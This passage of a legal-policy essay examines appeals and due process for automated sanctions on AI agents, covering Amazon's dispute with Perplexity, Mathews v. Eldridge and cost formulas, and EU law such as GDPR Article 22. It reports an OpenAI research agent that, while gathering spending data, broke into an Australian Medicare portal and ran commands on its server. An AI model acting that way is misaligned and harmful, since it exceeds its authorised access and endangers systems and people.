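On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, Yona reported for the legal site FindLaw. Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

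Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse users saw a popup about an unauthorised AI agent breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see people's passwords. On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law.

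Amazon could do all this because the August ruling only stopped it from using hacking law to get a court order against Perplexity. The judges did not order Amazon to admit any agent or to hear customers who object to a block, so the ruling gives nobody a right of appeal. But it helps show whose interests a block affects. If the customer is the one who enters the shop, then blocking the customer's agent turns the customer away, and the dispute involves the customer as well as the two companies.

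The same reasoning could also expose the customer to a lawsuit. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people will break contracts by accident if they don't check the terms of every site they visit, though he accepts that website owners need some legal power to repel attacks. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit, then lost on breach of contract and agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages. If a website can hold users to its terms for what their agents do, it should at least let them dispute whether the agent did what it is accused of.

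### What each party loses and knows

The user who gave the instruction may lose a purchase, a booking or a whole account. They know what they asked for and what came back, but usually not what the agent did in between, as people discovered when their agents silently fell back to an Antigravity login. Whoever hears the appeal should get the missing facts from somebody else, not refuse it because the user doesn't know them. Volume is a more practical worry. A website that blocks an agent with a million users can't hold a million separate hearings about one rule. It could let each user dispute a decision about their own account or transaction, and handle objections to the general block together.

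A deploying firm usually has the best case for standing, because it loses work and customers and controls the agent's settings, permissions and logs. But its interests can differ from those of the principal. The user who ran Antigravity for the conservation non-profit had good reason to appeal, but a contractor who had configured an agent badly might prefer to quietly move the client to another tool. The principal therefore needs a way to appeal without the deployer's consent.

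The agent's developer can lose its whole market in one decision. It knows the code, so it can often tell whether an unusual burst of requests came from a bug, but it may know nothing about a particular customer's instructions. The developer should be able to challenge decisions about the software itself, such as a blocked fingerprint, removal from a marketplace or loss of verified status. It has a much weaker claim to contest one user's suspension, though its evidence could still decide the case. An open-source project with hundreds of volunteers may have no one with the authority or money to represent it in a challenge.

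Model providers tend to lose little, perhaps some usage fees, when another company blocks an agent. They may hold records of the prompts and replies, so they are better suited to giving evidence than to bringing a challenge. But a block on everything built on a provider's model affects the provider as directly as a marketplace ban affects a developer. Often the provider imposes the sanction itself, as Google did in February, and the appeal is then against the provider's own decision.

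Suspending a whole organisation creates a conflict between it and the person accused. Suppose one employee's agent sets off a provider's abuse detector and the provider pauses the company's access. The employee wants to prove that nothing improper happened, but the company may find it quicker to accept the accusation, remove the employee and ask for everyone else's access back. If only the company can appeal, nobody may ever check whether the employee did anything wrong. If only the employee can appeal, the company's access depends on a factual dispute it may not care about. Each needs a separate appeal, because the company can be right that the pause is too broad even if the accusation is true.

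Anthropic's form for appealing a ban works only for someone logged in with the banned account. But if Anthropic has put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can log in and click "Request a review". This helps when the administrator is absent or is the person under suspicion. However, that member may not know what the unusual activity was, and Anthropic does not promise, in describing this option, to tell them. Companies that build products on Anthropic's models through its API have a related problem. Anthropic bases its warnings on violations across the entire API account, so a firm that serves thousands of customers through one account could receive a warning because of a few of them.

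Pausing everyone at the company for a short time is defensible while the company finds out who was responsible. The provider may not be able to tell, and someone who loses one login could carry on with a colleague's. The case for the pause is weaker once the company has identified the person and closed off their access.

Someone whom the agent harmed may want the sanction to stay. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The agent's operator may have a complete record, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. They also checked 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for clear accounts of safeguards. They found clear accounts of monitoring records in 37 documents, of ways to repair a wrong action in two, and of a way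 to challenge a wrong action in one. They chose documents rich in technical detail and looked only at what was made public, and research papers have little reason to describe a complaints process. The count is therefore stronger evidence that developers rarely write about challenges than that they rarely allow them.

The harmed passenger should be able to learn that an appeal is under way, submit evidence and object to an early reinstatement. But objectors should not have a veto. On a registry like ClawHub, a competitor could file the complaints that hide an add-on and then oppose every appeal. Requiring objectors to show that they were harmed themselves would keep out many such competitors. What an objector can prove also matters, since a passenger may know that somebody cancelled the ticket but not whose agent did it.

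### Whom the law lets in

European law offers several routes, and each defines who may use it differently.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions, but it protects only a "data subject", meaning an identified or identifiable human being. A company can't invoke it, although an employee might if the decision is about that employee. The Digital Services Act covers "recipients of the service", which include companies. It also opens an online platform's complaint process to people who have reported content, so a harmed third party may have a right to complain when the platform rejects their report.

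The platform-to-business regulation protects "business users", meaning firms or self-employed people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary such as a marketplace. It does not cover a firm whose agent only buys there. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation. The Platform Work Directive protects individuals who work through digital labour platforms, and its rules on automated decisions extend to the self-employed. Contract law mostly helps the account holder, wherever they live.

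The table applies these definitions to three cases. A "yes" means that the person or firm meets the law's definition, but each law also covers only certain services and decisions.

| Route | Whom it admits | Sole trader | Company with 500 agents | User of someone else's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Human beings | Yes | No | Yes, if the decision is about them |
| Digital Services Act | People and firms using the service, and those who report content | Yes | Yes | Only if they use the enforcer's service themselves |
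| Platform-to-business regulation | Businesses selling to consumers through the platform | If they sell there | If it sells there | Usually no |
| Platform Work Directive | Individuals working through a labour platform | If they work through one | No | If they work through one |
| Contract | The account holder | Yes | Yes | Only if the account is theirs |

For example, a potter might sell mugs through an online marketplace and use an agent to answer customers and adjust prices. If the marketplace's software suspends her shop, she has four possible routes, because she is a human being, a user of the service, a business user and the account holder. If she had registered a limited company and opened the shop in its name, she would do the same work and suffer the same loss, but she might not be able to use Article 22, because the decision would be about the company.

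The company with 500 agents has fewer legal routes than the potter and is more likely to need them. The detector in the earlier worked example wrongly flagged 0.5% of innocent agents. If a provider suspends the whole account whenever the detector flags any one agent, the chance that a blameless company with $n$ agents loses its account is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of agents, a company with 500 agents has about a 92% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Agents with the same configuration will often be flagged together or not at all, which would lower that figure, but a large deployer would still run a much greater risk than a small one. The company should be able to bring a single appeal for the whole account, and to argue that the provider should have stopped one agent and left the other 499 running. That argument is much easier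 to make if each agent has its own identity, as in Microsoft Entra.

For the traveller with the start-up's booking agent, the ability to bring a challenge depends almost entirely on whether the agent logged in. If it used the traveller's own frequent-flyer account and the airline froze that account, the traveller is the account holder and the decision is probably about them. If the agent visited as a guest, the airline may hold no information that names the traveller, and may have judged only a fingerprint that thousands of people share. The traveller can ask the start-up for a refund, but the start-up can't lift the block. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a customer using an agent built like Comet's would count as the person entering the airline's site, but would still have nowhere to send a complaint. A workable rule would let the traveller appeal through the start-up, or directly with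 proof that the agent was acting for them.

### Standing for the agent itself

Some researchers would make the agent answerable in its own name. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately as needed, without deciding whether an AI system is conscious. They are most concerned about agents that nobody owns. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner died, leaving no one to sue if it caused harm.

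The paper borrows a solution from shipping. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship and, if nobody pays the claim, sell it. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's funds or revoke the registration it needs to do business. The paper also draws on the *peculium*, a fund that Roman slave owners gave to slaves for trading, which capped the owner's liability. A modern version would require each agent to have capital or insurance to cover damage.

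These proposals would impose sanctions on agents, but they don't establish that agents should be able to contest those sanctions. In the shipping example, the ship's owners argue its case in court because they stand to lose it. Similarly, an owner who had put up the money for an agent's fund would have a good reason to appeal.

A remedy also has to benefit someone. An agent with no property can't keep compensation, and when an enforcer restores its access, the principal benefits because the work can resume. The US standing test applies here too, because a ruling can't repair a loss that the claimant didn't suffer. Leibo and colleagues accept the point about property, citing Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, and that giving them some would make it possible to deter them.

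That would answer the objection for an agent with money of its own, if the agent changes its behaviour to avoid losing it. Even if it doesn't, emptying its account would stop it from paying for servers, so the sanction could work without deterring it. But someone would still have to bring the appeal. The paper discusses guardians, who manage the affairs of a limited legal person such as the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which gained that status in 2017. A court could appoint a guardian for an ownerless agent that did useful work, and the guardian could appeal for the sake of the people who relied on the agent.

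In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register in which every AI system is a legal object tied to one or more identified people or organisations. They point out that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. An enforcer with access to such a register would know whom to notify of a sanction and whose appeal to accept. Leibo and colleagues doubt that a named sponsor is enough, because owners die, hide or deny that they could have foreseen what the agent did.

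Their doubt is persuasive for agents that nobody controls. It matters less for most automatic sanctions, where the enforcer suspends an account that someone opened and often pays for. The enforcer can already hear from that person or firm, so giving the agent a separate right of appeal would add a party with no new interest to represent. It could also do harm if a deployer used the agent's appeal to avoid answering questions about its own conduct.

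Leibo and colleagues also describe a system that would greatly increase the number of human challengers. It would define an agent by its relationships rather than as a separate individual. When an agent caused harm, the agents supervising it might lose some of their capacity, its peers might go on probation, and later agents from the same line might face closer checks. Each of those agents could belong to a different firm, and each firm would need standing to argue that its own agent had no part in the failure, even if everyone agreed that the agent that caused the harm was rightly sanctioned.

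## How much process is due, and whether it must come before the sanction

An enforcer that lets people appeal still has to decide how thorough the appeal will be, and whether to wait for it before acting. If it held a full hearing before suspending any account, thieves could use stolen accounts for weeks, but a blameless business could fail while waiting if the enforcer suspended first and reviewed complaints when it had time. US courts have worked on this choice for decades, because the Constitution forbids governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice of the accusation and a fair chance to answer it. Private companies generally don't owe anyone due process, but any enforcer can use the courts' method for deciding how much procedure a case requires.

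### Mathews v. Eldridge

The method comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a dispute over disability benefits. According to Justice Lewis Powell's opinion (1976), a worker named Eldridge began receiving benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 he told a state agency on a questionnaire that he was no better. The agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively decided his disability was over, giving its reasons and offering him time to send more evidence. Eldridge disputed one detail and said the agency already had enough evidence. The government ended his benefits after July. He could have asked the agency to reconsider, but he sued instead, arguing that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped paying.

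Eldridge had a strong precedent in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not cut off a person's welfare payments without first holding something close to a trial. They had to give detailed reasons in advance and let the recipient confront witnesses, present evidence in person and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide on that evidence alone and explain the result. The Court required all this because a wrongful cut could deprive someone of "the very means by which to live" during the dispute. It also thought many recipients could not argue their case well on paper.

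Powell wrote that courts should weigh three factors to decide what due process requires. The first is the private interest the decision affects. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of an additional safeguard. The third is the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. Powell reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, are not reserved for the poor, and that a worker who eventually won would receive all the missed payments. He admitted that the wait could exceed a year and that the hardship might be significant, but said a worker might have savings or qualify for other aid. He also expected a hearing to add little accuracy, because most cases depended on doctors' written reports. He predicted that if benefits continued until a hearing,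 nearly everyone would ask for one, and the government would rarely recover what it had paid to those who lost. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, called the assumption of limited hardship speculative. He noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed.

Most disputes about AI agents look more like Eldridge's case than *Goldberg*, because the important evidence is in logs that a reviewer can read without meeting anybody. But Powell relied on full back payment, and a provider that wrongly suspends an agent rarely compensates the agent's principal for lost work. An enforcer that cites *Mathews* as permission to act first should also consider that, before his payments stopped, Eldridge received a warning, reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply, and a representative could inspect his file.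 Google's users got none of that in February.

Eldridge's supporters argued that the high rate of successful appeals proved the procedure unreliable. Powell replied that the rate depended on which cases were counted. Among people who had lost at reconsideration and appealed again, 58.6% won. A footnote gives the reversal rate for all denials of benefits as 12.2%. About three quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which took a median of two months. Without them, the rate was 3.3%.

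The 58.6% is useful to someone about to appeal from a failed reconsideration, while an official estimating how many denials led to a long wrongful loss would start with the 3.3%. Even the 3.3% is not an error rate, because it treats every denial that nobody appealed as correct. Powell pointed out that reversals could also overstate error, since claimants could add new evidence at any stage and 30% to 40% of appealed cases included a fresh medical examination. A reversal therefore did not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. The overturn rates that platforms publish today should be read with the same care.

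### The test as an inequality

Powell did not write a formula, and he said that financial cost alone should not control the answer. But an enforcer can use a rough version of his test to compare safeguards. Take the cases in which someone contests a sanction. Let $p$ be the share of those sanctions that are wrong, $r$ the share of the wrong ones that a review corrects, $L$ the daily loss to an innocent principal, and $d$ the number of days of loss that a correction prevents. A review costs $c$. It also wrongly restores a share $g$ of the guilty agents, each of which then does harm $H$. The review is worth adding if

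$$p\,r\,L\,d \;>\; c + (1-p)\,g\,H$$

The left side is the wrongful loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the harm from bad agents it lets back in.

Suppose that 10% of contested sanctions are wrong and that a review corrects 80% of those. Each wrongful suspension costs the principal $2,000 a day, and a successful review shortens it by five days. The average saving per contested case is 10% × 80% × $10,000, or $800. The review itself costs $20. It also mistakenly lifts 2% of the correct sanctions, which make up 90% of cases, and each of these mistakes leads to $10,000 of harm. That adds an average cost of $180 per case, leaving a net gain of $600.

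If a guilty agent would do $50,000 of harm instead, the expected harm rises to $900 and the review loses $120 per case. The review breaks even when the harm is about $43,300. The table shows several ways to make a review worthwhile even for principals of high-risk agents.

| Change to the example | Wrongful loss prevented | Review cost plus harm | Net per contested case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800 | $200 | +$600 |
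| Harm of $50,000 | $800 | $920 | −$120 |
| Harm of $50,000, but a $200 review that restores only 0.5% of the guilty | $800 | $425 | +$375 |
| Harm of $50,000, but restored agents get limited access, which halves the saving and cuts the harm to $10,000 | $400 | $200 | +$200 |
| Harm of $50,000, but 53% of contested sanctions are wrong | $4,240 | $490 | +$3,750 |

A high-risk agent therefore calls for a more careful review, or for a return in stages. An agent that can move money might regain the ability to read accounts on the first day and to make payments a week later. The last row uses the error rate from the earlier example of 1,000,000 agents. With so many mistakes to correct, even a cheap and fallible review is well worth having. Enforcers often set their most sensitive detectors for dangerous agents, so a high potential for harm may well come with a high rate of false positives.

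Whether the review should come before the sanction is a separate calculation. Suppose that the enforcer will hold the same review either way. Each day it waits before imposing the sanction spares innocent principals a day of loss but gives guilty agents another day of activity. If $h$ is the harm a guilty agent does per day, waiting is better when

$$p\,L \;>\; (1-p)\,h$$

If 10% of the sanctions are wrong, the enforcer should wait only if an innocent principal's daily loss is more than nine times the daily harm from a guilty agent. For a daily loss of $2,000, the daily harm would have to be below about $222. If 53% are wrong, waiting is better even when the daily harm slightly exceeds the loss. The formula assumes harm builds up steadily. If an agent could do all its damage in the first hour, waiting even a day could defeat the purpose of the sanction.

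Total dollar losses don't show how much each principal can afford to lose. A retailer might lose $2,000 a day and recover, while a sole trader who loses $100 a day might miss the rent. The sole trader's case resembles *Goldberg*, and it is a reason to give people who depend on an account for their living a faster review than the averages would justify.

### When the state may act first

After *Mathews*, the Supreme Court let governments impose several kinds of sanction before a hearing. Its reasons matter more for automated enforcement than the outcomes of those cases.

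In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), Illinois had revoked a truck driver's licence under rules that assigned points to traffic offences and counted earlier suspensions. The Court accepted that a driver could not recover the time lost without a licence, whereas Eldridge could recover lost payments. It still allowed Illinois to revoke the licence before holding a hearing, partly to keep dangerous drivers off the road. The driver did not dispute his convictions and had been able to contest each one in court. Illinois only had to apply the rules to his record, so an earlier hearing could have caught little except clerical mistakes.

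An automated abuse score also combines signals under fixed rules, but usually no court or other outside body has checked the signals. An enforcer that suspends an account after three "suspicious" sessions may have counted correctly but misjudged all three. *Dixon* supports automatic action when the inputs are established facts, such as two earlier violations that the principal had a fair chance to challenge. It supports a suspension based on a fingerprint and a spike in traffic much less.

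*Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days if the driver refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four. A police officer had to report the refusal under penalty of perjury, and the driver could get a walk-in hearing at a registry office on the day the suspension began. The majority also worried that if drivers could keep their licences by demanding a hearing, more of them would refuse the test and request a hearing to gain time. Operators of abusive agents would have the same incentive to appeal if an appeal automatically delayed every sanction. Yet even a simple refusal could be disputed. Montrym said that about 20 minutes after refusing, he talked to a lawyer and asked to take the test, but the police turned him down.

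The Court decided *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) on the same day. In June 1976, a harness horse trained by John Barchi finished second at a New York track. Two days later, officials told him that a urine test had found a drug in the horse. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. New York's rules presumed that the trainer of a horse that tested positive had either drugged it or failed to guard it properly, though the trainer could rebut the presumption. The state suspended Barchi for 15 days without a formal hearing.

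The Court held that New York could impose an interim suspension once it had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe both that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi was at least careless. An expert's report of the test result and the presumption of fault were enough at that stage. But the law set no date for a hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days to decide after holding one. A trainer could easily serve all 15 days before the state had to prove its case, so the Court found the suspension unconstitutional.

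Only five justices in *Barry v. Barchi* decided that New York could impose the suspension before a hearing. The other four, in a separate opinion, left that question open but agreed that the state had to offer a full hearing immediately afterwards. All nine therefore agreed that delay made the procedure unfair. Their agreement about delay is the better lesson for an enforcer, because an interim sanction with no review date can become permanent without anybody deciding that it should. Delay also matters for short sanctions, because a three-day rate limit will usually expire before an ordinary appeals team opens the complaint. The enforcer therefore needs either a same-day check or a way to correct the record and repair the loss afterwards.

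Barchi was in much the same position as a deployer whose agent has misbehaved. A trainer controls the stable and is responsible for an animal that someone else may have secretly tampered with. A deployer likewise controls the agent's settings and answers for an agent that an outsider may have hijacked. In both cases the enforcer can see that something went wrong but not who caused it. The enforcer can reasonably start by presuming that the person in charge was careless, provided that person can show otherwise.

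The comparison fails in important ways. New York had tested a physical sample by a prescribed method, whereas the software that flags an agent may have measured only how unusual its traffic was. Barchi's duty was also easier to meet. He could lock a stable and decide who went in, but a deployer cannot inspect every page an agent will read, and the fault may lie in a model that the provider trained and updates. An agent may also misbehave without any outsider's involvement, by misreading an instruction in a way nobody expected. Finally, Barchi had more warning than many deployers get. His suspension came 16 days after the positive test, and he gave investigators his side during that time.

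The sanction can also reach further than it did in racing. When a trainer is suspended, the owner can send the horse to another stable. An agent's principal is in a similar position to the owner, but if the provider closes the account, the principal may lose access to the agent, its settings and its stored work all at once. A presumption that the deployer was careless should not extend to the principal.

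How strong the evidence must be before an enforcer acts is still a matter of judgment. In a transcript from the US Supreme Court case *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a lawyer says that under *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) a hearing could wait if the government had an important interest and "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not without basis". Homar was a university police officer who lost his pay after his arrest on drug charges, and Mallen was a bank official under criminal indictment. The Court let both suspensions begin before a hearing. In each case, a body outside the employer or regulator (a police force for Homar, a grand jury for Mallen) had found grounds for the accusation.

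Enforcers that use AI detectors usually have no such outside check. They could partly make up for this with a second, independent signal, such as a confirmed complaint from a victim, or by having a person review the evidence within an hour. They should be careful about adopting the timeline in *Mallen*, where the Court accepted a law that allowed up to 90 days for the hearing and decision. That wait might be tolerable for a bank official with savings, but it would outlast many of the projects for which people use agents.

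*Culley v. Marshall* (2024) involved two Alabama women who lost the use of their cars because of other people's drugs. Halima Culley's son was driving her car when police stopped him and found marijuana, and Lena Sutton had lent hers to a friend who was carrying methamphetamine. Alabama law protects innocent owners, and both women eventually won their cars back, but it took more than a year. They argued that the state should have offered an early hearing on whether it could keep the cars while their cases were pending.

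The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three. It held that the Constitution requires a timely hearing on the forfeiture itself but not a separate, earlier one. The majority relied on older forfeiture cases instead of the *Mathews* test, which the dissenters wanted to apply. The dissenters also stressed that police departments often keep the money from forfeited property, which gives them a reason to prolong the process.

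Culley and Sutton were in much the same situation as a principal whose agent someone else has misused. They lost, so a principal cannot assume a constitutional right to a quick interim hearing, even when the enforcer is a government. *Barchi* probably still stands, because the ruling concerns seized property rather than suspended licences. But constitutional law sets only a minimum. The state kept the women's cars for over a year even though the women had good defences, so an enforcer designing an appeals process would do better to copy the walk-in hearing in *Mackey*.

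### An intrusion too fast for a hearing

The best recent argument for stopping an agent before its principal can respond is a breach in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI's research team used an agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent tried various techniques to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The Straits Times called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (*OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026).

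Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the portal at around 4 to 5am on 19 June. In a later email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, OpenAI said that the agent, without an account or password, had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

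Nobody stopped the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its response and for the unauthorised access, which had happened during internal training and evaluation. The government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

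No hearing could have finished in time to prevent the intrusion. The agent's failed attempts at the health institute might have been enough to justify pausing it, and a pause at that point would have protected the Medicare portal. If the agent had been doing legitimate research, OpenAI would have lost only a few hours. Pausing an agent before a hearing is clearly right when a mistaken pause would do so much less harm than the agent might.

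But neither OpenAI nor the government detected the intrusion while it was happening, so the breach doesn't show that automatic suspensions would have worked. It also involved no innocent principal, because OpenAI built the agent, ran it and gave it the task. A block would have fallen on the company responsible. If Services Australia had blocked every agent that used an OpenAI model, it might have cut off people who were using one to look up public Medicare information. The case supports quickly blocking only the agent involved, which gives the enforcer time to hear from the people the block affects.

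### Objections to the test

Lawyers and scholars have criticised *Mathews* since the Court decided it, and automation adds to their complaints. The most obvious difficulty with applying it here is that the due process clauses restrict governments, so Google's users could not have relied on them in February. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bind YouTube merely because it hosted public speech, and the same distinction between private companies and the state applies to due process.

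A company that is private in legal form can still owe due process if it exercises powers that a state has given it. The New York Racing Association operates racetracks under a state franchise. In 1983 Judge Meyer, writing for New York's highest court, held that the association could shut out a licensed jockey when it had reasonable cause to suspect misconduct, but had to give the jockey due process. He found that it had failed to do so for Lazaro Saumell. In 2021 a federal judge stopped the association from enforcing its suspension of the trainer Bob Baffert while his lawsuit continued. A private contractor that screens agents for a public benefits website might face a similar argument. Most AI providers and marketplaces would not, because they do not exercise state-given powers.

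A private company can still choose to use the test, but it has less reason to than the public would like. In the first worked example, the review produces a net gain of $600 because it saves innocent principals $800. A provider that bears the $20 cost and the $180 of harm, but none of its customers' losses, would lose $200 on the same review. That result can change if customers leave for a competitor. The people behind blocked agents have less influence over Cloudflare, because they are not its customers.

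Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that good procedure does not explain why a company should hold this power. He accepts that written rules and appeals can make private decisions less arbitrary, but cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's point that a corporation's authority does not come from the consent of the people it governs. Abiri wants public law to set binding limits on such companies and give the public ways to contest and shape their rules. This is a good argument for legislation, but it doesn't weaken the case for appeals in the meantime, because a suspended user needs the account back whether or not the provider should hold this power.

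In 1976, soon after the decision, the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that the Court had considered accuracy and cost but had no adequate theory of what due process is for. A hearing can also recognise a person's dignity by treating them as someone who deserves an explanation and a chance to answer. On this view, a government that never listened to anyone would be treating people badly even if it always reached the right result.

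Companies don't have dignity in this sense, and many disputes about agents are purely commercial. A business that wants its shopping agent unblocked mostly cares about getting the right answer quickly. But enforcers also accuse people, sometimes of terrible things. A man whom Discord banned over a picture of a game had an interest in clearing his name as well as in using his account. Abiri, drawing on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, notes that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when they get reasons they can understand. That might persuade a company to explain itself, but it would not satisfy Mashaw, because the company would be showing respect only when doing so benefited the company. The practical answer is to give everyone who faces a serious sanction reasons and a chance to reply, regardless of the calculation, and to use the inequality only to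 decide whether to add more expensive steps.

Many of the quantities in the calculation are guesses. Powell wrote that no one could predict how many extra hearings a ruling for Eldridge would cause. An enforcer that never reviews its decisions may treat the lack of known errors as a reason not to start reviewing them. The choice of estimate can decide the result. In the example with $50,000 of harm, the review would lose about $720 per case using the 3.3% from *Mathews* and gain more than $4,200 using 58.6%. Neither figure measures errors, but an enforcer that wanted to justify its existing procedure could easily find a low estimate.

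An enforcer needs to know only whether the error rate is above the break-even point, which it can check by sampling. With harm of $10,000, that point is about 2.7%. Checking a random sample of 200 contested sanctions at $20 each would cost $4,000. If careful reviewers found that 10% were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 6% and 14%, which is high enough to justify the review. With harm of $50,000, the break-even point is about 11.3%, which falls inside that range, so the enforcer would need a larger sample. Harm is harder to estimate because the worst cases are rare and a single one can do more harm than thousands of ordinary mistakes.

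Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines the case-by-case approach. Traditional law separates making a general rule from applying it to a person, with different safeguards for each, but software combines the two. A programmer who translates a policy into code may change it by accident, and the program then applies the altered rule to everybody. Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. A claimant might prove at a hearing that one payment was wrong without anyone finding the faulty code.

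Her criticism identifies a real mistake in how people often use *Mathews*. An investigation of the software might cost $50,000, far too much to spend on one person's appeal. But if it uncovered a bug like Discord's, which had wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts, it would cost about $6 per account. The enforcer should therefore compare the cost of an investigation with the losses of everyone the fault may have affected. This fits Powell's reasoning, because he wrote that courts should judge a procedure by how it works in most cases, not in rare exceptions.

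Appeals can help find such faults if the enforcer looks for patterns in them. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that government agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to flaws in the system. It also says agencies should be able to reproduce a past decision, which requires recording which software version made it, and should stop using automation if people cannot effectively contest the results. These recommendations concern government decisions about individuals, but a company that retrains its detector every few weeks needs such records just as much. Without the old version, a reviewer might run the agent's traffic through the new one, get a harmless score and never learn why the agent was blocked.

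Individual review remains necessary even if the enforcer fixes its software promptly. A detector might correctly flag ten agents for sending malicious requests when nine belonged to criminals and an outsider had hijacked the tenth. Auditing the code would not reveal the difference, because the software worked as intended. Someone has to look at the tenth agent's records and hear from its principal.

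## What European law gives the affected party

Unlike American due process, European law also binds private companies, and in some cases requires them to explain an automatic sanction and let the affected person contest it. These duties come from several laws, and which ones apply depends on who lost access, what kind of service the enforcer runs and what its software was assessing.

Suppose a freelance maths tutor in Ghent finds her pupils through an online tutoring platform. Her AI agent answers parents' enquiries, offers lesson times and sends invoices. On the night that exam results come out, it sends 140 replies in an hour. A separate company supplies the platform with fraud scores from 0 to 100, and this burst raises the tutor's score to 91. The platform's software suspends every account that scores above 85, so by morning she can't see her bookings or contact the parents.

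### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the wording suggests that somebody has to object first. The article protects the tutor only if there is a decision about her, it rests "solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.

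It may be unclear who made the decision. The fraud company can argue that it only supplied a number, and the platform can argue that it doesn't know how that number was calculated. The CJEU addressed this in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when starting, continuing or ending a contract. The judges reasoned that borrowers would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the lender wouldn't have the necessary information.

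The tutoring platform draws very strongly on the score, because its software suspends everyone above 85. The tutor can therefore demand an explanation from the fraud company, even though she has never dealt with it. The platform's suspension of her account is also a decision. The case would be harder if the platform weighed the score against ten other signals, because the CJEU did not have to say in SCHUFA how much influence is enough. The German court had already found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling fits scores for web traffic less well. Cloudflare scores individual requests, and Article 22 does not apply if nobody can link a request to a person.

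The word "solely" leaves open how much a human has to do. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not established the staff's qualifications, and the drivers had had no real chance to tell the staff their side.

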